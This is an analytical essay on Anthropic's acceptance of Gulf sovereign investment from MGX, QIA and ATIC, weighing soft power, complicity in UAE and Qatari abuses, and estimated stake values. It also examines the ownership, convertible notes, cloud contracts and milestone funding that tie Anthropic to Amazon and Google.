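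Applied literally to investors, this test would not exclude MGX, because it doesn't exclude MGX as a customer. Anthropic's list of supported countries includes the UAE, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan, so it is not limited to democracies. The difference in treatment is therefore mainly between China and the Gulf, and much less between customers and investors. But the reasoning behind the rule also fits the Gulf. MGX's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so the company would find it extremely hard to refuse an intelligence service.

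There is good reason to be stricter with customers than with shareholders, because customers get to use the model. The most troubling detail in The Intercept's article may therefore be that G42 and MGX had both set up their servers to let staff use Anthropic's tools. Its reporters found this in DNS data, the records that connect website names to numerical addresses. The records don't show what anyone did with Claude, and it may have been ordinary office work. But if the danger is that authoritarian governments get access to frontier AI, G42's account with Anthropic deserves more scrutiny than MGX's shares.

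### Soft power

Amodei's instruction to "hold firm" covers explicit requests, but a company can also accommodate an investor who hasn't asked for anything, and outsiders can't easily tell when it has. Suppose an Anthropic employee deletes a paragraph about Emirati surveillance from a draft policy paper. The employee may have wanted a shorter paper or worried about offending MGX, and might not be sure which, but the published text would be the same either way.

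The May 2026 paper's omission of the UAE is only weak evidence that Anthropic defers to its Gulf investors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company deferring to such investors would leave the UAE out of such a paper 95% of the time, and that an independent company writing about China would leave it out 80% of the time. A reader who began with a 30% suspicion that Anthropic was deferring would raise it only to about 34%. Public criticism of Emirati surveillance, or of the July 2026 chip rule, would be much stronger evidence of its independence, because a company afraid of its investors would rarely risk it.

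The investor's identity makes this problem worse. A pension fund wants little beyond a return, but Tahnoon chairs both the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which has estimated assets of more than $1 trillion, and the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. According to Outlook India, his commercial roles and security priorities "run along the same axis".

A deal with the Trump family shows why people worry about this combination. Four days before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, two of Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. A company tied to Tahnoon received 49% of the equity, according to Fortune (2026). Tahnoon met Trump that March, and two months later the administration pledged to let the UAE have about 500,000 advanced AI chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The White House denied any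 conflict of interest, and the order of events doesn't prove one. But a state investor may have aims that don't appear in the contract, even if its terms are "purely financial."

An AI company that accepts money from MGX also has some reason to expect the fund to invest again. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in 2026, which was its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

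The best reply is that investors have soft power only over a company that depends on them, and Anthropic now depends on Gulf funds much less than Amodei expected in 2025. Its revenue has grown many times over, and since the listing it can sell shares to the public. A fund that threatened to stay out of the next deal would have little leverage, at least while public markets remained enthusiastic. But Anthropic's compute commitments are so large that it may one day need investors in a worse market.

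That is a fairly good answer to the charge of harm, but it doesn't solve the problem of verification. Anthropic could reduce that problem by publishing any requests it receives from state investors, along with its answers. Such a record would miss anything the company conceded without being asked, but it would let outsiders check the testable part of Amodei's promise. None of this shows that a Gulf fund has ever pressed Anthropic for anything.

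### Precedent

The argument that rivals already take Gulf money doesn't limit how much Anthropic can accept, so critics can point to how far its position has already shifted. Anthropic turned away Saudi buyers in 2024 but sought Emirati and Qatari money in 2025, and MGX invested in February 2026 and again in May. Each step was a small change from the last, so Anthropic never had to defend the full shift at once.

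Other AI companies can also cite Anthropic as a precedent. Before Anthropic took the money, an AI executive who wanted Gulf investment could expect to hear that a rival with similar costs had turned some of it down. Anthropic's reputation for scruples makes the precedent especially useful, because observers may conclude that if Anthropic accepts the money, taking it must be ethically acceptable. As soon as the memo leaked, Tangermann took it as a sign that even companies that had "banked on ethical practices" were giving them up.

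Gulf rulers may also benefit from being associated with Anthropic. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes a long-term Emirati strategy to improve the country's international reputation, partly by hosting popular global events. A stake in an AI company known for its ethics could plausibly serve the same purpose.

If Anthropic publicly explained why the investment was acceptable, it would weaken the charge of hypocrisy but not this objection, because the explanation would give other companies a justification to copy.

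Anthropic's acceptance of Gulf money probably did little to make that money more respectable, though. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round the same year and then became a founding partner of Stargate. By the time MGX bought into Anthropic's Series G, it was already an established backer of American AI.

Anthropic also has not built data centers in the Gulf, the step critics would most expect next. It states on its policy page that it is exploring data centers in "other democratic countries", which would exclude the Gulf. This is evidence that taking Gulf money is less likely to lead to further concessions than the objection implies. The evidence is limited, because Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money also looked like a fixed position, and Amodei announced a different position about sixteen months later.

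A company that wanted to avoid setting a bad precedent could state publicly what it would refuse even if every rival accepted it. Amodei came close to this when he ruled out data centers in the Gulf, but only in a private message that later leaked. The policy page is public, but it describes what Anthropic is currently looking for and doesn't commit the company to anything in the future.

### Complicity

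When Anthropic's shares rise, its Gulf investors get richer, and those investors belong to governments that abuse people. Amodei admitted this in the memo, so the charge of hypocrisy is weak and the argument is about harm. He treated the UAE and Qatar together, but their records differ enough that they need to be considered separately.

UAE courts have imprisoned much of the country's organized opposition. In March 2025, a court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents after a mass trial that Human Rights Watch considers unfair. Forty-three of the defendants had received life sentences, and Ahmed Mansoor, one of the country's best-known human rights defenders, had received 15 years. The charges arose from peaceful activism, chiefly the founding of an independent advocacy group in 2010. Most of the defendants had been in prison since a 2013 trial on similar grounds.

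Emirati repression also reaches abroad. In January 2025, the authorities designated 11 dissidents and relatives, along with eight British companies linked to them, as terrorists without a hearing. The US State Department's *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* lists credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and the repression of people in other countries, and says the government took no credible steps to identify and punish the officials responsible.

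The most serious allegations concern Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023. The RSF captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025, and UN investigators found that its killings and sexual violence there bore "hallmarks of genocide" against the Zaghawa and Fur communities, according to Mishra's *Sudan* (2026), a UN News report.

Human Rights Watch (2026) presented evidence that an Abu Dhabi security company had hired hundreds of Colombian fighters who went on to support the RSF, and that recruits passed through an Emirati military base on the way. One fighter said Emiratis trained him there and officials never stamped his passport. Another contractor said he later trained RSF recruits in Sudan, many of them "young children".

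In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission reported grounds to believe that a network involving people and entities in the UAE, Chad, Libya and Somalia had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign personnel. The UAE denies backing the RSF militarily (Le Poidevin, *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes*, 2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with the use of a military base in the UAE, which Human Rights Watch calls a highly centralized authoritarian state. The evidence concerns the Emirati state and a private security company, not MGX.

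Most of Qatar's abuses take place inside the country. Migrant workers make up more than 91% of the population, and Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Qatar* (2026) describes wage theft, confiscated passports and deaths that the authorities neither investigate nor compensate. The monthly minimum wage is about $274 and has not risen since 2021. Workers who leave an employer without permission can face criminal charges, even if they are escaping abuse.

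Qatari women need a male guardian's permission to marry and to take many government jobs. Sex outside marriage, including between people of the same sex, is punishable by up to seven years in prison, and criticizing the emir is a crime. The government has deported members of the Baha'i religious minority, apparently for their faith alone. Freedom House's *Qatar* (2026) gives the country 25 out of 100, which still counts as "Not Free". But Human Rights Watch's chapter on Qatar describes nothing comparable to the Emirati role in Sudan.

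Defenders of the investment can reply that the returns are too small to affect any of this. If an Emirati fund had put $1 billion into Anthropic at the Series G valuation in February 2026, its stake would have been worth between $3 billion and $4 billion at the November listing, allowing for the new shares Anthropic sold in between. The Congressional Research Service puts the assets of the UAE's sovereign wealth funds at more than $3.1 trillion, so the profit would have increased them by less than a tenth of a percent. A government that rich can pay for prisons and mercenaries without returns from Anthropic, and its funds would have earned at least some of that profit from other investments.

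This is a strong reply if complicity means causing abuse. Many people also think it wrong to enter a partnership with someone who is committing atrocities, even when the partnership makes no difference to the victims. On that view, the objection depends on who the partner is and what it is doing at the time, and the size of the return is irrelevant. The view can't apply to every connection with a bad government, or Anthropic would have to stop selling in much of the world. It is strongest when the company chooses its partner, the partner is an arm of the state, and the abuse is grave and current.

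MGX meets these conditions much more clearly than Qatar's QIA does. MGX also raises the sharpest concerns about surveillance and soft power, because of its chairman. Anthropic could have taken Qatari money and declined Abu Dhabi's, much as it had ruled out Saudi buyers in 2024. In the published extracts from his memo, Amodei gives no reason for treating Qatar and Abu Dhabi alike.

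## What Gulf investors received and what Anthropic conceded

Abu Dhabi became an Anthropic shareholder in March 2024, sixteen months before Amodei told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment. It bought the shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX, so none of the money went to Anthropic. That purchase has probably earned Abu Dhabi more than all the Anthropic shares it has bought since.

### Who bought what

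FTX arranged to sell part of its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic for $884 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The sale covered two thirds of FTX's holding and was split among about two dozen investors. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, a sovereign wealth fund of the Abu Dhabi government. ATIC bought 16,664,167 shares for $500 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic*.

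That works out at $30 a share. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists the same price on its *Anthropic stock* page for new shares Anthropic sold that month and for shares Google bought in October 2023. ATIC paid the going rate and profited because Anthropic grew, although Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, describes the FTX sale as having "firesale prices".

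Anthropic's founders could reportedly reject buyers. If so, they let Abu Dhabi buy shares in the same sale from which they excluded Saudi Arabia. Anthropic already had a Gulf state among its shareholders in July 2025, so the new step in the memo was to seek Gulf money for the company itself.

Hussain Sajwani, founder of the Dubai property developer DAMAC, also bought Anthropic shares from FTX. He paid $50 million for about 1.67 million of them, a tenth of what ATIC bought. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* describes him as the first notable investor from the region, which overlooks ATIC. Sajwani says his stake is now worth about $3 billion, while Forbes estimates $1.9 billion, nearly three quarters of it from the FTX purchase. The Forbes figure is easier to reconcile with the share price. Sajwani's FTX shares were worth about $1.6 billion at the end of Anthropic's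 first day of trading, so his later purchases would have to be worth about $1.4 billion for his stake to reach $3 billion. He says he has bought more shares in every round, but DAMAC has not published the size of its holding.

Most of the case against Gulf money doesn't apply to Sajwani, because his profit goes to him and not to a government. But he does have a stake in AI policy. His company, DAMAC, builds data centers in several countries, and in January 2025 he stood beside Donald Trump and announced a $20 billion plan to build them in the United States.

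Forge lists Qatar's QIA among the investors in Series F, which closed in September 2025, about six weeks after the memo. Series F is the earliest round in which Forge lists a Gulf state fund. QIA invested again in Series G and, as Zawya reported, in Series H. None of these sources says how much QIA invested.

MGX had a more prominent role in Series G. The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX co-leads $30 billion funding round in AI startup Anthropic* named it as a co-lead, behind GIC and Coatue. Two days before Anthropic announced the round, Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. That would be at most about 3% of the $30 billion raised, so unless MGX then increased its offer, it contributed only a small share despite being a co-lead. MGX later invested in Series H and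 bought more shares in the public offering.

The table shows what a dollar invested at each stage was worth when trading closed on November 19, 2026, at $97.17 a share. The last column adjusts for Anthropic's ten-for-one share split in September 2026, according to the Chinese financial news item *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (东方财富网, 2026).

| Date | Buyer | Purchase | Reported amount | Value of $1 at first close |
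|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ATIC (Abu Dhabi state) | FTX's shares | $500 million | $32.39 |
| 2024 | Hussain Sajwani's DAMAC (private) | FTX's shares | $50 million | $32.39 |
| September 2025 | QIA (Qatari state) | Series F | Unknown | $6.89 |
| February 2026 | QIA | Series G | Unknown | $3.75 |
| February 2026 | MGX (Abu Dhabi state) | Series G | Hundreds of millions | $3.75 |
| May 2026 | MGX and QIA | Series H | Unknown | $1.65 |
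| November 2026 | MGX | Public offering | Unknown | $1.17 |

### MGX's $20 billion gain

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg the firm's Anthropic stake showed an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at that closing price. A few hundred million dollars invested in Series G could not have grown anywhere near that much in nine months.

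ATIC's purchase is the likely explanation. Its size as a share of Anthropic follows from the terms of the FTX sale:

8% × 2/3 × ($500 million ÷ $884 million) ≈ 3.0%

The share count implies a similar stake. Anthropic's valuation that month was $18.4 billion, or about 613 million shares at $30 each, and ATIC's block was 2.7% of those.

ATIC's stake had fallen from 3% of Anthropic to about 0.9% by the listing, because the company issued shares to new investors, employees and holders of its convertible notes. ATIC held about 167 million shares after the split, and the $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing implies roughly 18 billion shares in total. ATIC's shares were worth $16.2 billion at the first close, a gain of $15.7 billion on the original $500 million. An undiluted 3% stake would have been worth more than $50 billion.

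MGX's $20 billion gain probably includes the gain on ATIC's shares, though Varghese does not say whether it does. If MGX put $900 million into Series G, near the top of the reported range, it would have gained about $2.5 billion. Series H shares had gained only 65 cents on the dollar, so MGX would have needed to put about $27 billion into that round to earn the remaining $17.5 billion. The whole round was $65 billion, and other firms led it. Shares from the public offering had gained 17 cents on the dollar and could not have made up the difference either.

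The figure is easy to account for if it includes ATIC's block. ATIC's $15.7 billion and the $2.5 billion from Series G make up all but $1.8 billion of it, and MGX could have earned that with about $2.8 billion of Series H shares.

Other details fit this explanation. MGX owned part of Anthropic before Series G. Grigera Naón links the Abu Dhabi buyer of FTX's shares to Mubadala, the sovereign fund that co-founded MGX. MGX's spokesperson also said that investing over several rounds had kept its average entry price attractive, which suggests that it did not invest most of its money in 2026.

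MGX could have built an early stake some other way, so this isn't proof. A $1 billion investment in Series E, in March 2025, would have gained about $16 billion. Forge doesn't list MGX as an investor in that round, but it also omits MGX from Series H, which MGX did join. If the $20 billion does exclude ATIC's shares, Abu Dhabi's combined gain was about $36 billion.

On the likelier reading, MGX's stake was worth perhaps $24 billion, or between 1% and 2% of Anthropic. The Intercept guessed in June 2026 that the UAE's stake was relatively small because MGX had invested late. It was about right on the percentage but overlooked the 2024 purchase. The Chinese news report *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (界面, 2026) points out that a stake of this size also makes MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding the founders and strategic shareholders such as Amazon.

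The gain adds about 0.6% to the UAE's $3.1 trillion of sovereign wealth, several times what a $1 billion investment in Series G would have added. It is still unlikely to change what the Emirati government can afford, but it is no longer negligible, so one part of the argument about complicity needs revising.

Much of the gain, however, has little to do with Amodei's memo. If ATIC's shares are included, they account for more than three quarters of it, and Anthropic received nothing for them. Refusing all Gulf investment in 2025 would have reduced Abu Dhabi's gain by only about $4 billion. Abu Dhabi gained more from the 2024 decision to let it buy shares from FTX.

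MGX's profit was also only on paper, and Anthropic's stock fell 9% the next day, which would have cut that profit by about $2 billion. Abu Dhabi may not get all of the profit, either. Dina (2026) reports in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that MGX raised nearly $50 billion for a fund that took money from outside investors. If that fund holds some of the Anthropic shares, those investors will get part of the return.

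### Control rights

Amodei wanted Gulf investment to be purely financial, and the formal terms look consistent with that.

Forge lists the same economic terms for all investors in Series F, G and H. They bought preferred stock with a liquidation preference of one, so if Anthropic were sold or wound up, they could take back what they had paid before ordinary shareholders got anything. They could instead convert each preferred share into one ordinary share and benefit from any rise in value. The stock also carried a 6% dividend that did not accumulate if Anthropic skipped it. These terms are common in venture capital and do not favor a Gulf fund over Fidelity or Sequoia.

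The listing gave MGX some votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) assigns one vote to each Class A share, the kind MGX bought in the public offering. If MGX owned 1.4% of the company, all in Class A shares, it would have almost 2% of the Class A stock, because Amazon and Google hold their 28% as non-voting Class N shares. Class A holders share 49.9% of the vote on general business, so MGX would have about 1% of the total vote.

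Anthropic kept to its limit of "purely financial" investment, although a stake with votes does not quite meet it on a strict reading. MGX's 1% cannot outvote founders who hold 50.1%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board, and MGX has no vote on those directors.

Investors in private companies often negotiate contracts outside the charter that give them a right to regular financial information, or a right to buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage. MGX's repeated purchases are equally consistent with having the second right and with simply considering the stock a good investment. Neither Forge's data nor the coverage of the rounds shows whether MGX or QIA has such an agreement.

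### Data centers in the Gulf

Abu Dhabi was the obvious place for Anthropic to break the memo's second limit, because G42 is developing a data center campus there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster, and the developers expected to open its first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) lists OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as G42's partners, but not Anthropic.

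Anthropic's known contracts are for computing capacity outside the Gulf. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by capefearadvisors, traced several of them through the filings of Anthropic's suppliers. One is a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. Another is an agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two groups of data centers. Either side can cancel that agreement on ninety days' notice.

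MGX sometimes combines finance with computing. In France, according to Varghese, it announced a venture with the AI company Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance to develop up to 3 gigawatts of capacity, with priority access for Mistral. A similar arrangement with Anthropic in Abu Dhabi would have clearly breached the memo. Neither Varghese's survey of MGX's investments nor Hancock's survey of Gulf AI deals mentions one.

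Neither survey mentions an Anthropic office in the Gulf or a contract with a Gulf government. This is weaker evidence, because both could easily have missed a small office or a confidential contract. A sales contract would not break the memo's limits anyway, since Amodei approved of serving customers in the region. A list of Anthropic's own leases would also miss any Gulf data center where a cloud company ran Claude for its customers.

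Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX also links it financially to Gulf investors in a way the memo did not anticipate. Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year for computing capacity, and several Gulf funds had invested in SpaceX or xAI before the two merged in 2026. Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into xAI shortly before the merger and ended up with SpaceX shares. MGX also owns part of SpaceX. When its directors reviewed the investment in October 2026, they noted faster revenue growth from leasing out computing capacity, to which Anthropic contributed as a customer.

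Gulf states can therefore profit from Anthropic's spending as well as from its stock. These states include Saudi Arabia, whose money Anthropic reportedly turned down in 2024. Anthropic has not broken its rule on location, and a minority shareholder in SpaceX cannot seize the machines. But a company can do little to keep its money from particular governments once they own stakes across the industry.

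### Policy

A policy concession would be harder to spot than a data center. The best candidate is a footnote in Amodei's January 2026 essay, which takes a softer position on data centers than the memo. The essay was published four months after QIA joined Series F and a few weeks before MGX joined Series G.

The essay as a whole, though, is modest evidence that Gulf money had not softened Amodei's views. Elsewhere in it, he lists non-democratic countries with large data centers among the actors most likely to seize power with AI. He didn't name the UAE, but few countries fit the description better. An executive trying to please Abu Dhabi just before a funding round would probably have left that passage out, or at least made the category vaguer.

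There is less evidence from later in 2026. The coverage of Anthropic's Gulf investors mentions no position by the company on the July rule that eased Emirati purchases of American AI chips. Public criticism of the rule would have been a strong sign of independence.

If Anthropic did stay silent, the silence alone would not show why. It might have been protecting its relationship with MGX, avoiding a fight with the Trump administration, or it might have concluded that controls on an American partner mattered less than controls on China. MGX's public comments don't suggest that it asked for anything. According to Varghese, MGX said the Series H money would pay for more computing power and for further research on safety and on how models arrive at their answers.

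The record to December 2026 shows no breach of the first two limits and no proven breach of the third. The third finding is less certain because an argument that Anthropic chose not to make would leave no trace, whereas a board seat or a gigawatt data center would be hard to hide.

### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Judging by the evidence about MGX, Gulf state funds invested far less than the $100 billion or more that Amodei thought the Middle East could provide.

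MGX's reported $20 billion gain suggests that it put at most about $7 billion into Anthropic. If ATIC's shares accounted for $15.7 billion of that gain, MGX's other shares accounted for about $4.3 billion. MGX would have paid about $7 billion for those other shares if it had bought them all in Series H, the most expensive private round, and less if it had bought some in Series G. This estimate excludes ATIC's $500 million, which went to FTX.

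Anthropic could have done without the Gulf's money, because it had barely begun to spend the capital it had raised. Mowshowitz noted that it had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. Without MGX's investment, it would have had about $124 billion. Subtracting QIA's contribution, whose size is unknown, would lower the figure further, but that contribution would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

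Anthropic's cash looks small next to its compute commitments. In October, Mowshowitz put those commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times what the company had on hand. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts the future leases for computing and infrastructure alone at $417 billion. An investor told Semafor in June that Anthropic was performing "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt.

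This argument supports raising a lot of capital but gives little reason to raise it in the Gulf. MGX's investment before the listing would probably cover less than 1% of Anthropic's $800 billion in commitments. Anthropic has to cover nearly all of them from revenue and other investors, whether or not it takes Gulf money.

Gulf funds may also have helped Anthropic sell its shares at a higher price by adding competition among investors. Suppose that without MGX and QIA, Anthropic had been forced to sell its Series G shares for 2% less. It would have needed to issue about 2% more of them to raise the same $30 billion. The round represented about 8% of the company, so existing shareholders would have given up roughly another 0.16% of it. That is a real loss for shareholders, but it would hardly have stopped Anthropic from developing frontier models.

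All of this relies on hindsight. In July 2025, Amodei could not have known that quarterly revenue would reach $17 billion a year later, and rivals were planning data centers that cost several times as much as Anthropic had ever raised. If growth had stalled, a few billion dollars from Abu Dhabi or Doha could have mattered a great deal. Running short of capital would have been much worse for Anthropic than raising too much, so it made sense to look for more investors than it expected to need.

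But the uncertainty ended within about six weeks of the memo, when Anthropic closed a $13 billion round at two and a half times the share price investors had paid in March. QIA is one of twenty investors that Forge lists for the round. By the time MGX joined Series G in February 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $14 billion, according to The Circuit. Bloomberg Law had expected Series G to raise more than $20 billion, and it raised $30 billion.

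Amodei's fear of falling behind was therefore a reasonable justification for approaching Gulf investors in July 2025, but a much weaker one for accepting MGX's money seven months later. By then, Anthropic could have turned down several hundred million dollars and still completed its largest funding round up to then.

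## What Amazon and Google own and what influence it gives them

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%. Lichtenberg takes these figures from the final prospectus. Neither company has a vote, but together their stakes are worth more than ten times Abu Dhabi's. The two companies' roles as Anthropic's suppliers, resellers and competitors give them more influence than their shares do.

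### The size of the stakes

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Shares after the listing | 1.94 billion | 1.77 billion |
| Part of the company | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Total invested | about $18 billion | about $33 billion |
| Shares still to come from notes | 1.55 billion | none |
| Contractual ownership cap | 12% | 14.99% |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud spending | $110 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

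Google paid nearly twice as much as Amazon for a slightly smaller stake. Google invested at least $20 billion in 2026, when Anthropic was already expensive, while Amazon had committed its first $8 billion by the end of 2024. By Lichtenberg's figures, the two companies had a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion at the listing price.

The percentages in the table were slightly out of date within a day. Anthropic announced that its underwriters had bought all 147 million extra shares available to them, which reduced Amazon's stake to about 14.5% and Google's to about 13.3%.

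The choice of share count makes a bigger difference. The prospectus bases its percentages on the 13.2 billion shares that existed after the listing, worth $1.10 trillion at $83 each. The $1.5 trillion valuation in the headlines also includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, mostly to employees and Amazon. capefearadvisors puts this wider count at 18.1 billion shares. It reduces Google's stake to 9.8% but raises Amazon's to 19.2%, because it includes all the shares Amazon can still claim.

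### Amazon's convertible notes

Amazon made much of its early investment through convertible notes. The notes have a principal of $6.2 billion and convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at an average of $3.37 each. At the listing price those shares were worth $152.8 billion, almost 25 times what Amazon lent.

Amazon could not convert all its notes at once, because its contract lets them convert only while its stake stays at or below 12% of Anthropic. Notes for 293 million shares converted at the listing. The rest became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic must repay in cash any that remain at maturity.

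If Amazon converted everything, it would add 1.55 billion shares both to its own holding and to the total:

(1.94 + 1.55) ÷ (13.22 + 1.55) ≈ 23.6%

Amazon's 14.6% stake seems inconsistent with a 12% cap. Most likely, the contract calculates the cap from a larger share count than the one behind the 14.6% figure. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion, which is between the number of shares in existence and the number on the widest count.

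The cap protects Anthropic less than it might seem to. Amazon had the right to waive it for the listing and chose not to, so Amazon at least partly wants the limit. The cap also restricts only how much Amazon holds at one time. Amazon can convert more whenever Anthropic issues new shares or Amazon sells some of its own, so it could alternate between selling and converting until it had collected the whole gain, without ever holding 23.6%.

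Google's stake in Anthropic is capped at 14.99%, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If Google's purchase at the listing had taken it over a contractual threshold, it would have received a note for the excess instead of shares (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026).

The notes also distort Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic has to record them as a debt at their current value, which rises with its share price. It valued them at $130.5 billion at the end of September and took a charge of $94.3 billion for their increase over nine months, so the large losses it reported in 2026 came partly from its own rise in value. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' filings and found that Amazon valued the same notes at $146.2 billion on the same day.

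### The suppliers' private placement

Seven companies in the supply chain for Anthropic's computing power bought $26.0 billion of non-voting Class N shares alongside the public offering, at the same price of $83 per share.

| Buyer | Amount | Role in Anthropic's supply |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | Cloud computing and its own AI chips |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Hardware, under an agreement made in July |
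| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | Leased equipment, for about $125.2 billion in rent over five years |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | High-bandwidth memory |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | Cloud computing, for at least $47.2 billion by June 2033 |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | Chip manufacturing |

The buyers had already promised much of this money in some form. AMD had agreed to invest up to $5.0 billion under its supply agreement. Google was exercising an option, and its purchase reduced what it had to provide under a separate financing facility, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

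The placement came to only 2.37% of the company. Nvidia paid $10 billion for 0.91%, which would give it little influence even if the shares had votes. Any influence Nvidia does have comes from its chips.

### The cloud bill

If Anthropic spends less than the minimums in its compute contracts with Google and Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, spreads the minimums evenly over the length of each contract and gets about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11.0 billion for Amazon. Together, these equal about 40% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

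Anthropic's payments matter much less to Amazon and Google than to Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors' figures, the yearly amount is about 4% of the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, and 1.5% of Amazon's. Losing the contract would affect Amazon's cloud division more, since the contract makes up about 19% of the work its customers have ordered but not yet received.

A signed contract also limits Google, which cannot easily threaten to withhold capacity it has agreed to deliver and earns nothing until the machines are running. A supplier has more leverage over what the contract leaves open, such as the terms of the next contract or which customers get machines first when chips are scarce. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies might put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested."

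Safety critics have a different reason to worry about these contracts because they make it expensive to slow down. Anthropic owed its computing suppliers $69.8 billion for the 12 months after September 2026. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the offering and placement brought in another $117.6 billion before fees. It could therefore have paid that year's computing bills without any revenue and had about $180 billion left for other costs.

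A longer pause would be harder to afford, because more than $800 billion in commitments falls due after that first year. Anthropic would probably have to ask its suppliers to release it from part of what it owed. Google and Amazon would then have far more influence over the company than they do while it is growing, just when it was trying to act on a safety concern.

Google and Amazon account for only about 26% of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in compute commitments, but Anthropic may depend on Google more than this share suggests. Broadcom helps make Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. If the equipment in the Broadcom lease is TPUs, as seems likely, another $125 billion of Anthropic's spending relies on Google's technology. Sean also reports that Anthropic expects to use a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which it left out of its table of obligations.

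### Selling Claude through competitors

Many businesses buy Claude through an account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 the share was about 44%, down from 48% in the same months of 2025.

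That 44% was worth roughly $14.6 billion. Fees to the companies that resell Claude rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites.

A marketplace owner could raise its fee, give its own model a better position or stop selling Claude. It is unlikely to stop selling Claude as long as customers want it, because they could buy it from another cloud or directly from Anthropic. But a bank that has approved Amazon as a supplier and committed to spending a certain amount there may find it easier to try Amazon's Nova models than to sign a new contract with Anthropic. Each marketplace therefore has some power over Anthropic, but much less than the 44% would give a single owner.

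Anthropic told investors that the marketplaces also give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate," and that its partners might learn things about its operations that would help their own competing products. If Google knows what a customer pays for Claude, its salespeople can use that price as a starting point when they offer the customer Gemini.

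The investors' access to Claude seems to be limited. In January 2025 or earlier, The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the agreement, that neither Google nor Amazon had access to Claude's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that someone would need to copy it. Both companies nevertheless run Claude in their own data centers, so the barrier consists largely of contracts and security measures.

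Owning part of Anthropic only slightly reduces an investor's incentive to compete with it. Suppose Google wins a customer from Anthropic and $100 of profit moves from Claude to Gemini. Google gains that $100 but loses about $13 as a shareholder. It also loses any cloud business and marketplace fees from the customer's use of Claude, which might be a larger loss. Google therefore has good reasons to want Anthropic to do well, but it would usually still prefer to win a customer when the two compete directly.

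### Funding that depends on milestones

In April 2026, Google committed $10 billion to Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion if the company met certain milestones (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Under the contracts published with Anthropic's listing documents, Google can tie its $30 billion to revenue targets, while Amazon's later money depends on amounts of computing capacity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic blacked out the specific targets.

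A revenue target could affect safety more directly than any other term in these contracts. If Anthropic delays a model for two months to test it, it loses two months of sales, and if it is near a target, it might also lose access to billions of dollars from Google. The target would reward an early release even if nobody at Google asked for one.

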